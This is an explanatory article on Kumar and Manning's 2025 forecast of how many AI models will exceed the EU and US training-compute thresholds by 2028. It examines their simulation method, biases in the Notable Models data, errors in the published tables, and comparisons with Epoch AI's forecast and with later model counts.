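# Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many AI models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds by 2028

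## Compute thresholds and the question the forecast answers

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

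Training a large language model takes far more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. About 110,000 A100s running at full speed would take a week to do that much computation. Large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of peak speed, according to the documentation in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, and *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the length of the GPT-4 run at 90 to 100 days. A developer repeating the run on A100s in the same time would therefore need roughly 16,000 to 29,000 of them.

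OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimated it from second-hand reports about the hardware and training duration, and grades the GPT-4 entry "Speculative", meaning a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. That grade reflects the least certain of several recorded values, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade implies. Because the numbers are so large and rough, people mostly reason in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is one OOM and raises the cost about tenfold. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates for those two levels, which they call optimistic, were $7 million and $70 million for chip rental alone.

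Lawmakers became interested in training compute because they wanted to single out models that might cause large-scale harm, and nobody can measure that risk directly before a model exists. Developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because they plan large runs and reserve the hardware in advance, as recital 112 of the EU's AI Act also states. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model.

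The other argument for compute thresholds is that compute correlates with capability. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute goes with lower prediction error in training, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These correlations are all loose, so they recommend using a compute threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds much the same position across the recent literature, which now treats training compute as an initial screen and no longer as a complete regulatory regime.

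In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined how closely training compute tracks performance. They tested 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by regressing their MMLU-Pro scores, a broad measure of knowledge and reasoning, on training compute, release period and developer. For the best-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Across all 809, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and two models from the same developer could differ about fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. A compute threshold therefore identifies the most capable models well when it is set near the compute used by the largest current models, and much less well when it is set far below that level. Even among leading models, a newer and more capable model can use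 less compute than an older one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains.

### Two limits and a forecast

The EU AI Act sets the lower of the two limits, 10^25 FLOP. If training a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, took more compute than this, the Act presumes it is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. The limit was unchanged in the text consolidated to July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The higher limit, 10^26 FLOP, comes from the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, an export-control rule that the US government has since withdrawn. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* announced the framework along with a new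 control on model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control applied to "controlled models", which were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about twice the EU limit and a fifth of the American one.

Both thresholds are absolute, meaning they stay at a fixed amount of compute while training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed them. Iyngkarran Kumar was at the University of Edinburgh and a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute where Sam Manning works. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in April 2025 and presented it as a poster at a workshop on technical AI governance at that year's International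 Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are medians from their simulations.

The two figures overlap, since every model above the higher limit is also above the lower one.

### The Notable Models dataset

Kumar and Manning used historical data from Epoch AI's Notable Models dataset. The dataset includes a model if it was highly cited, was expensive to train, had many users, set a new state of the art, or was historically important. About 450 entries had an estimate of training compute, and Kumar and Manning fitted their forecasting model to the 296 of these from 2017 to 2023.

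Kumar and Manning left out 2024. The newest year of such a list is the least complete, and small models are more likely to be missing than large ones. A very large model qualifies on cost the day its developer announces it, while a small one may take years to collect the citations it needs (then 1,000). According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the guide to what enters the database, less prominent models can also take months to appear. The data for a recent year therefore contain too few models in total and too high a share of large ones. A forecaster who fitted a trend to them could easily mistake the delay for a change in how developers divide their compute between large and small models.

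A milder version of the same bias affects every year of the data, and it matters a good deal for interpreting the forecast. The dataset includes nearly all models near the frontier, the largest training runs to date, but a smaller share of models trained with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a second forecast built on the same data and published about a month after Kumar and Manning's, reports that at least 324 models were likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Of those, 156 were notable, and only 84 were notable and had a specific compute estimate, so a forecaster working from the dataset would have seen roughly one in four.

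The dataset had no such gap at 10^25 FLOP in 2025, because that threshold was still close to the frontier. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, the first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2028. The EU's 10^25 threshold would then be three orders of magnitude below the largest run, about as far from the frontier as 10^23 was in 2025, or slightly closer. Epoch AI warns that two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, a projection of notable models could be a quarter of the true total or less. The 165 is therefore best read as the number of models that would be included in a dataset like this one, and the number that exist may be much higher.

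Whether it will be four times as high is less clear. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000, and a model that cheap can easily escape notice. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that holds, a run of 10^25 FLOP will still cost between one and two million dollars at the end of 2028, and organisations that spend that much on a model usually disclose it. The undercount at 10^25 could therefore be smaller than the 2025 figures for 10^23 suggest, though this is an inference from price and nobody has measured the undercount.

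The dataset's entry rules have changed, which could affect any check of the forecast against it in 2028. Epoch AI now requires 5,000 citations for entry by the citation route. Entry by the cost route requires a training cost of at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI has also added a sixth route, the discretion of its staff. Since cost rises roughly in step with compute, the 1% rule covers only models within about two orders of magnitude of the frontier. If the largest run in 2028 is above 10^28 FLOP, a model at 10^25 will no longer qualify on cost. The list would then show fewer models above the EU limit than under the old rules, and the rule change alone would make the forecast look too high.

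### What counts as a model

The forecast is a cumulative count of released models. Each model enters the total in the year of its release and stays there, even if its developer later retires it. The figure of 165 for the end of 2028 therefore includes models released in earlier years and any that are no longer in service. The forecast excludes models that companies keep for internal use, however large they are.

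Deciding which models exceed a compute threshold takes judgement, even in hindsight. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. For many of the 33 it had no training details and inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. An error of that size could mean that a model such as Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is actually below the threshold.

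Developers often take an expensively trained base model, train it further for a particular use or to reason at greater length, and release the result under a new name. The dataset mostly counts such a family as one model. For instance, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its V3 model, and Epoch AI's forecast counts the two as one. Kumar and Manning's forecast uses the same data, so it mostly follows the same convention.

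Outsiders cannot confidently apply the one-per-family rule when a developer doesn't disclose which base model a system was built on. Epoch AI's list of 33 models, for example, has separate entries for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch says o1 and o3 were probably built on some base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but OpenAI had not disclosed which one.

Whether regulators count derived models separately can easily outweigh every other uncertainty in the forecast. If each base model above 10^25 FLOP has two descendants that a regulator counts separately, the forecast's 165 models become 495 without any additional large training runs. Heim and Koessler argued against this way of counting in 2024, saying that measuring every fine-tuned version afresh would be extremely burdensome and would bring far more companies under regulation.

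EU practice has mostly turned out to match Kumar and Manning's choice to count one model per family. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model right at the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main run. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. On those figures, hardly any modification would create a new model, although developers have since put more compute into this later stage of training. Counting one model per family would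 be a poor match for a law that looked at each released version separately.

### Why the number matters

A regulator needs more staff if a threshold covers several hundred models than if it covers a dozen. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only the Commission can enforce the EU's rules for these models, and it does so through its AI Office. The office needs people to receive notifications and judge the quality of providers' risk assessments, and it has to hire them before the models arrive. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

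Each additional model may require its developer to complete another round of evaluation and paperwork, and this work is spread unevenly across developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models. Companies of that size can handle the work. As the price of compute falls, however, a fixed threshold will begin to cover firms with far smaller budgets, which Heim and Koessler saw as a problem both for those firms and for the regulator that has to oversee them. The largest companies can now train models at this scale with little difficulty. Lee estimated that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre alone had enough capacity for 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

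## How the forecast is made, step by step

Kumar and Manning project how much computation the world will use for AI each year, take the share that goes into training released models, and work out how many models of each size that share could train. They chose not to fit a bell curve or something similar to the sizes of past models and extend it, because it was unclear whether any standard curve fitted the data, and because they expected total compute to be a strong limit that is fairly simple to project. The second forecast, by Epoch AI, starts instead with the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

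Each step depends on an assumption. For the main assumptions, Kumar and Manning also published results under an alternative. These results can be compared with their baseline median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### Growth of AI compute

The growth rate is a blend of two figures. In the Notable Models dataset, the total compute used to train each year's models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning assume that training took a roughly constant share of all AI computing in those years, so that total AI compute grew at the same rate. Their other figure, 3.4-fold a year, comes from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They give Dean's figure three times the weight because a more detailed analysis lies behind it:

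0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

Each simulation adds random noise to this rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weights are subjective. Giving the historical trend a weight of 0.1 lowers the growth rate to 3.7 and the 2028 median to 150. A weight of 0.5 raises them to about 4.9 and 195.

They seem to have misread the 3.4, however. In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leading AI company's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold. The product, 3.4, is the growth of one company's compute. Kumar and Manning take the 1.5 to mean that a growing share of the world's stock is put to use, and so apply 3.4 to AI compute as a whole. (They also swap the two parts of the 2.25. Dean has chip efficiency growing 1.35-fold and chip production 1.65-fold.)

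The higher rate may still be reasonable, since the leading companies train most of the models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, whereas by its count the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### The share that trains released models

In the baseline, training released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving models to customers, running research experiments, generating synthetic data and other internal work.

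These shares also come from Dean, who estimated them for a leading AI company modeled on OpenAI and called the estimates a best guess. Dean expects the training share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027 as the company shifts compute to automated research. Kumar and Manning thought this too aggressive for a baseline and kept 30% for 2028.

Their alternative uses shares from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. In GATE, training uses 90% of compute in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026, which raises the 2028 median to 221. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE may count research experiments as training, which would explain part of the gap. GATE's split also calls for caution because it is what an imaginary planner would choose to maximise people's consumption over time, rather than an estimate of what companies do. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that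 GATE's outputs are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the broad patterns.

### The largest model's share

The method sorts models by their size relative to the year's largest model, so Kumar and Manning need to estimate that model's size. They do this using the largest model share (LMS), the fraction of the year's training compute for released models that goes into the largest one. In the dataset, GPT-3 used 46% of the total in 2020 and Google's Minerva 540B used 15% in 2022. Google's Gemini Ultra used 37% in 2023, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP out of 1.35 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning exclude 2018, when an image-recognition model used 78%, as an outlier.

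The remaining values are spread fairly evenly between 0.10 and 0.50. Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 0.05 because they found that low values strongly affect the count. For 2025 to 2028, they also replaced the uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely, with a lognormal one, which favours low values. This lowers the median LMS from 0.275 to 0.158.

Kumar and Manning's reason is that they expected more developers to compete at the frontier, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently begun to do. An LMS of 0.5 allows at most two developers to train a model of the largest size that year, while an LMS of 0.05 allows up to 20. With uniform sampling, the 2028 median is 137.

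The switch to a lognormal distribution is therefore a judgement about where the market is going, which the historical values alone would not justify. About half of the draws fall below 0.158, which is roughly the 2022 value, the lowest that Kumar and Manning cite. Epoch AI's forecast lies in between. In its median scenario, total training compute is about five times the largest run, which implies an LMS of about 0.2.

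For 2024, Kumar and Manning fixed the largest model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the dataset's figure for GPT-4o, instead of drawing an LMS.

### The split between large and small models

Let m be a model's training compute divided by that of the year's largest model, so that the largest has m = 1. Let A(m) be the fraction of the year's training compute spent on models of size m or smaller. Kumar and Manning plotted A against m for each year from 2017 to 2023, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and found that the points lay close to a straight line:

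log A(m) = k log m + b

All of the year's compute goes to the largest model and those below it, so A(1) = 1. That makes b zero and leaves

A(m) = m^k

The exponent k is the allocation gradient. Going up one order of magnitude (OOM) in model size multiplies the compute used by 10^k. With k = 1, models within one OOM of the largest receive 90% of the compute, those between one and two OOMs below it receive 9%, and the next band receives 0.9%. The actual shares in 2023 were 90%, 8.6% and 1.0%. Fits for individual years gave k between about 0.9 and 1.1, and each simulation draws k uniformly from that range.

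Small changes in k matter because small models take little compute to train. At k = 1, each band has a tenth of the compute of the band above it and its models are a tenth of the size, so every band contains the same number of models. At k = 0.6, compute falls only about fourfold from one band to the next while model size still falls tenfold, so each band contains about 2.5 times as many models as the one above.

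To account for the small models missing from the dataset, Kumar and Manning tried values of k from 0.5 to 0.7. This raised the 2028 median to 359, a far bigger change than any other alternative produced.

### Drawing the models

The earlier steps give each band of model sizes a compute budget for the year. The simulation draws models at random from a band until their combined compute meets or exceeds the band's budget, then does the same for the next band. It adds the new models to those from earlier years and counts how many are above each threshold. Kumar and Manning run the procedure 1,000 times, and the median is the middle result.

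### A shortcut for the median

A short formula approximates the published medians without simulation. It does not appear in Kumar and Manning's paper, but it follows from their assumptions when k = 1.

Call the year's training compute for released models C and the largest run M, so that M = LMS × C. With k = 1, A(m) = m, which means that models with training compute between x and x + dx receive a fraction dx/M of the total, or C dx/M. Each of these models uses x, so their number is C dx/(M x), which equals dx/(LMS × x). Adding these up from a threshold T to the largest run M gives

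new models above T in a year = ln(M/T) / LMS

where ln is the natural logarithm.

To apply the formula, start with the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute in 2023 and multiply by 4.125 for each year that follows. From 2027, also multiply by 0.75, because the training share falls from 40% to 30%. Using the median LMS of 0.158 and the 23 models that the simulation has above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, the results are:

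| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | Running total | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 22.7 | 46 | 45 |
| 2026 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 31.7 | 77 | 77 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 38.8 | 116 | 117 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 47.8 | 164 | 165 |

The formula also gives roughly the right starting point. The projected total for 2024 is 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, of which GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 is about 7%. From that share, the formula gives about 20 new models, in addition to the four from 2023 already in the dataset.

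A match this close is partly luck. The simulation draws the LMS from a distribution, and averaging the formula over that distribution gives about 176 for 2028. With the uniform distribution, the average is 137, the same as the published median, but the formula gives only 112 at the midpoint of 0.275. The shortcut is more useful for seeing what drives the count than for replacing the simulation.

Kumar and Manning don't state the sizes of the largest runs in the table, although anyone using the forecast relies on them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little above the 2025 figure. Dean projects a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP ending in February 2026 and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP ending in March 2027, which is about a year ahead of the implied path.

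### What moves the count

The LMS has a strong effect because the formula divides by it. A lower LMS also makes the largest run smaller, but that run appears only inside the logarithm, where the change does much less. Halving the LMS to 0.079 raises the number of new models in 2028 from 48 to about 87. (The effect reverses only when the largest run is less than about 2.7 times the threshold.)

Kumar and Manning show the same thing with a simple example in which developers spend 10^30 FLOP in a year and k = 1. Each one-OOM band contains about 56 models with an LMS of 0.05, and five or six with an LMS of 0.5. These counts are somewhat higher than the formula's 46 and 4.6 because Kumar and Manning divide each band's compute by the geometric mean of its limits, which is below the average size of the models in the band.

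The growth rate has a weaker effect because, once the LMS is fixed, it acts only through the logarithm. Raising the historical trend's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 almost quadruples total compute in 2028 but raises the published median by only 30%. Replacing Dean's 3.4 with the 2.25 he gives for the world's stock would lower the blended growth rate to about 3.3 and the 2028 count to about 140. This drop is noticeable but smaller than the one from 165 to 137 that comes from using a different distribution for the LMS.

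The training share matters less than the count of 221 models from GATE's shares suggests. Kumar and Manning start from training compute recorded in 2023, so only changes in the share after that year affect the count. If the share had already been 90% in 2023, GATE's later fall to 70% would give about 163 models by the formula, almost the same as the baseline.

The published run seems instead to jump from a 40% share in 2023 to 90% in 2024. It has 46 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, twice the baseline figure. Epoch AI had counted 24 by then. Keeping Dean's 20% share for 2028 would also make little difference, removing about three models.

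For values of k other than 1, the same derivation gives

new models above T in a year = k × [(M/T)^(1 − k) − 1] / [(1 − k) × LMS]

At k = 0.6, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning tried, this gives about 400 models by the end of 2028, roughly a tenth more than their 359. At k = 0.8, it gives about 240.

The formula also converts an estimate of the dataset's undercount into a value of k. If the dataset includes nearly all models near the frontier but only a quarter of those two OOMs below it, k for all models is about 0.7, and the count for 2028 is around 300. A k of 0.5 would mean that the dataset misses nine out of ten models two OOMs below the frontier, a much larger gap than the one in Epoch AI's figures. The 359 figure is therefore better read as a high estimate than as the baseline corrected for missing models.

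### Errors in the published tables

The preprint server lists only one version of the paper, and several errors in its tables remain uncorrected. The most serious is that the table meant to show the counts for k between 0.7 and 0.9 repeats the one for GATE's training shares. The counts for k are therefore missing, and the 221 in that table does not show the effect of k. The formula gives 240 for k = 0.8, but this is only a rough substitute for the missing count.

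The caption above the growth-rate results with a 2028 median of 150 swaps the weights, giving 0.9 to the historical trend and 0.1 to Dean's figure. The counts only make sense with the weights the other way round, because putting more weight on the faster trend would raise the counts.

The table showing how developers divided their compute in 2023 has an error in its three smallest shares, which are fractions with a percent sign added. They appear as 0.00011%, 0.0010% and 0.010% but should be about 0.011%, 0.1% and 1%. In the tables for the toy case, the average model sizes are ten times too small, but the numbers of models are right.

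## What the forecast says and how it compares with the record

Kumar and Manning give each result as a median with a 90% prediction interval, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of their 1,000 simulations. The figures below are running totals of released models at the end of each year.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
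| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The intervals extend further above the median than below it. At 10^25 FLOP in 2028, the upper end is 141 models above the median and the lower end is 62 below. Much of this asymmetry comes from the largest model share (LMS). The model count varies roughly with 1/LMS, so low draws of LMS raise the count by much more than high draws reduce it.

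Kumar and Manning advise readers to use the whole interval instead of the median, but the interval covers only uncertainty about the forecasting model's parameters. It doesn't account for the smaller AI models missing from the dataset, so the real uncertainty is wider, mostly on the high side.

### Growing totals and flat frontier counts

The medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The additions rise steadily because, in the shortcut formula ln(M/T)/LMS, the largest run M grows about 4.1-fold a year, which adds 1.4 to the logarithm. Dividing 1.4 by the median LMS of 0.158 gives about nine more new models each year than the year before, or seven in 2027, when the training share falls.

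When yearly additions rise by a roughly constant amount, the total grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. The median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028.

Kumar and Manning also forecast counts for frontier-connected thresholds, which cover models whose training compute is within a set distance of the largest training run to date. These counts include only each year's new models and are not cumulative.

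| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 OOM | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) | 7.3 |
| Within 1 OOM | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) | 14.6 |
| Within 1.5 OOM | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) | 21.9 |

The medians barely change from year to year, and the formula suggests that this stability is largely an assumption. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, M/T is always 10. The count is then ln(10)/LMS, or 14.6 at the median LMS, and does not depend on growth in compute. Kumar and Manning also draw the LMS from the same range in every year from 2025 to 2028.

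Kumar and Manning's median count of models within one OOM changes with the LMS. For 2024, when the LMS is about 7%, the median is 31, twice as high as in later years. The historical count also varied a good deal. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

### The test against 2020–2023

Kumar and Manning checked the model by running it on past years, a procedure called retrodiction. Each cell below gives the observed number, then the simulated median and 90% interval.

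| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 2; 1 (0–4) | 9; 13 (8–27) | 29; 29 (19–60) | 54; 54 (36–128) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 3; 2 (0–3) | 8; 8 (3–10) | 19; 22 (13–44) |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 4; 4 (0–5) |
| Within 0.5 OOM | 3; 6 (1–12) | 4; 4 (1–19) | 5; 5 (1–12) | 5; 4 (2–18) |
| Within 1 OOM | 7; 12 (5–24) | 19; 9 (5–34) | 16; 9 (4–28) | 11; 9 (5–35) |
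| Within 1.5 OOM | 11; 18 (8–39) | 27; 15 (8–51) | 22; 15 (7–44) | 17; 14 (9–50) |

All 24 observed values fall inside their intervals. Kumar and Manning take this as considerable evidence that the intervals for 2025–2028 will also contain the observed values, which seems too strong a conclusion.

Kumar and Manning chose the ranges for the LMS and the allocation gradient k using data from 2017 to 2023, so the model was partly fitted to the years it then reproduces. Fitting it only to data up to 2020 and then predicting 2021 to 2023 would have been a harder test.

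The 24 cells also provide less evidence than 24 independent comparisons would. Four have an interval of 0–0. The other 20 count many of the same models, because each running total includes the previous year's models, and every model within 0.5 OOM of the frontier is also within 1 OOM. If those 20 cells were independent and the intervals well calibrated, about two values should have fallen outside their intervals. None did, but with only four years of overlapping data, this is little evidence about calibration. Several values are close to an edge, such as the 9 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2021, for which the interval was 8–27.

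Another problem is that the retrodiction used a uniform distribution for the LMS, while the forecast uses the lognormal one, so these results don't show how well the forecasting version would have done. The observed frontier counts offer limited and mixed evidence. Counts within 1 OOM average 13, closer to the forecast's 14–16 than to the 9 that the uniform version gives for most years. Counts within 0.5 OOM average about 4, which fits the uniform version better.

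The only comparison outside the fitting period is for 2024, when the forecast gives 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI counted 24. The close match is encouraging, but Kumar and Manning had included the size of that year's largest training run as an input.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI forecast somewhat higher numbers in May 2025 with a different method. It estimated the size of the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the cluster's cost grows about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030, and the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

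It then projected that the number of notable models published each year would grow by 18% a year, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run by 11%. Finally, it drew models from the historical spread of sizes since 2010, adjusted to match the projected number near the frontier.

The conservative and aggressive scenarios change three of these inputs. In the conservative scenario, AI progress is disappointing, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and only three models a year are within one order of magnitude of the largest run. In the aggressive scenario, the cluster costs $1 trillion and 56 models are within that range in 2030.

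The two forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP are below, with Kumar and Manning's year-end figures listed under the start of the next year.

| Start of year | Epoch AI, conservative | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, aggressive | Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 10 | | 7 (3–11) |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | | 80 | | 47 (27–81) |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 | |

The medians are close until the start of 2027 and then diverge. During 2027, Epoch AI's median scenario adds about 50 models above 10^26 FLOP, while Kumar and Manning's adds 23.

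Faster growth in the largest training run explains only a little of this gap. Epoch AI's median scenario has no model above 10^28 FLOP before 2028, so its largest run in 2027 is at most about twice the 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP implied by Kumar and Manning's method. By the shortcut formula, the larger run would add no more than five models.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two methods spread models below the frontier. With k = 1, every order of magnitude contains the same number of models. In Epoch AI's distribution, few of the year's models are near the top (11 out of 162 in 2030), and many more are some distance below. As the frontier moves up, models in this crowded region pass a fixed threshold and the count climbs quickly. Kumar and Manning's variant with k between 0.5 and 0.7 also puts more models lower down, and its median reaches 113 at the end of 2028 instead of 81.

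Epoch AI tested its method more strictly by fitting it to data up to a cutoff year and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Across the four highest compute thresholds, the prediction was off by 5 models on average with a 2022 cutoff and by 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff. The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not check the step that derives compute from investment.

Epoch AI also checked whether its scenarios would need more electricity than anyone could supply. The median scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, about half of what Epoch AI expects all AI to use. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. The aggressive scenario's figure of 528 is therefore much less likely than the median scenario's 235.

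Agreement between the two forecasts is weaker support than it looks, since both extrapolate from the same dataset.

### Counts since April 2025

The midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33, which is a good match, although Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 such models when they published in April.

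The count of 33 is also uncertain. Epoch AI rated only nine of its compute estimates as high-precision. It called ten speculative and gave no figure for eight of those. For OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo video models, for instance, it inferred from the quality of the videos and the developers' resources that training had passed the threshold. One of the nine high-precision entries, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, so it would not count as a released model. If all 22 of the borderline models that Epoch AI left out were above the threshold, the total would be 55.

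A few doubtful cases make up a large part of the count above 10^26 FLOP. The list has two models above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI thought Opus 4 could have used as little as 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25.

A few months later, Epoch AI's article on GPT-5's training compute suggested that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million. If both models had the same ratio of compute to cost, GPT-4.5 would be well above 10^26 FLOP. With Grok 4 added, the total by late summer 2025 was between 2 and 4. The forecast for the end of that year was 7, with an interval of 3–11.

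Epoch AI's list cannot be used to check the forecasts for the end of 2025 or 2026, because it lacks even Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out in mid-2025. The full database is a public file that Epoch AI updates daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), so anyone can filter it by training compute. But the filter would miss models with no compute figure. On the mid-2025 list, it would have dropped eight models and returned 25 instead of 33.

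The remaining figures are also very uncertain. Epoch AI treats a "Likely" estimate as accurate to within a factor of 10, so a model listed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be below the EU threshold or above the American one.

Developers are also disclosing less. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish dataset sizes or training durations, the main inputs to a compute estimate, for several of their most resource-intensive models. This report therefore has no sound count to compare with the forecast medians of 45 and 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, or 7 and 24 above 10^26.

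Counting notable models of all sizes is easier because it doesn't require compute estimates. Using a copy of Epoch AI's data from February 2026, Stanford HAI counted 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Late additions will probably raise the recent figures, but they don't yet show the 18% annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario. If the number stays near 95, half of all notable models in 2028 would have to exceed 10^25 FLOP for Kumar and Manning's forecast to be right. That is possible because the threshold will be far below the frontier by then, but their method includes no check of the total number of models against such a ceiling.

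### Training compute since April 2025

Both forecasts assume that the largest runs will keep growing fast. GPT-5 was an early exception. According to Epoch AI, new methods for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the earlier pre-training compute. These methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI needed more time and experiments to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used them on a smaller model, GPT-5.

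Kumar and Manning tie the size of the largest run to total compute, but at OpenAI the two moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its flagship model shrank. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes large developers putting a lot of compute into experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to a very large run.

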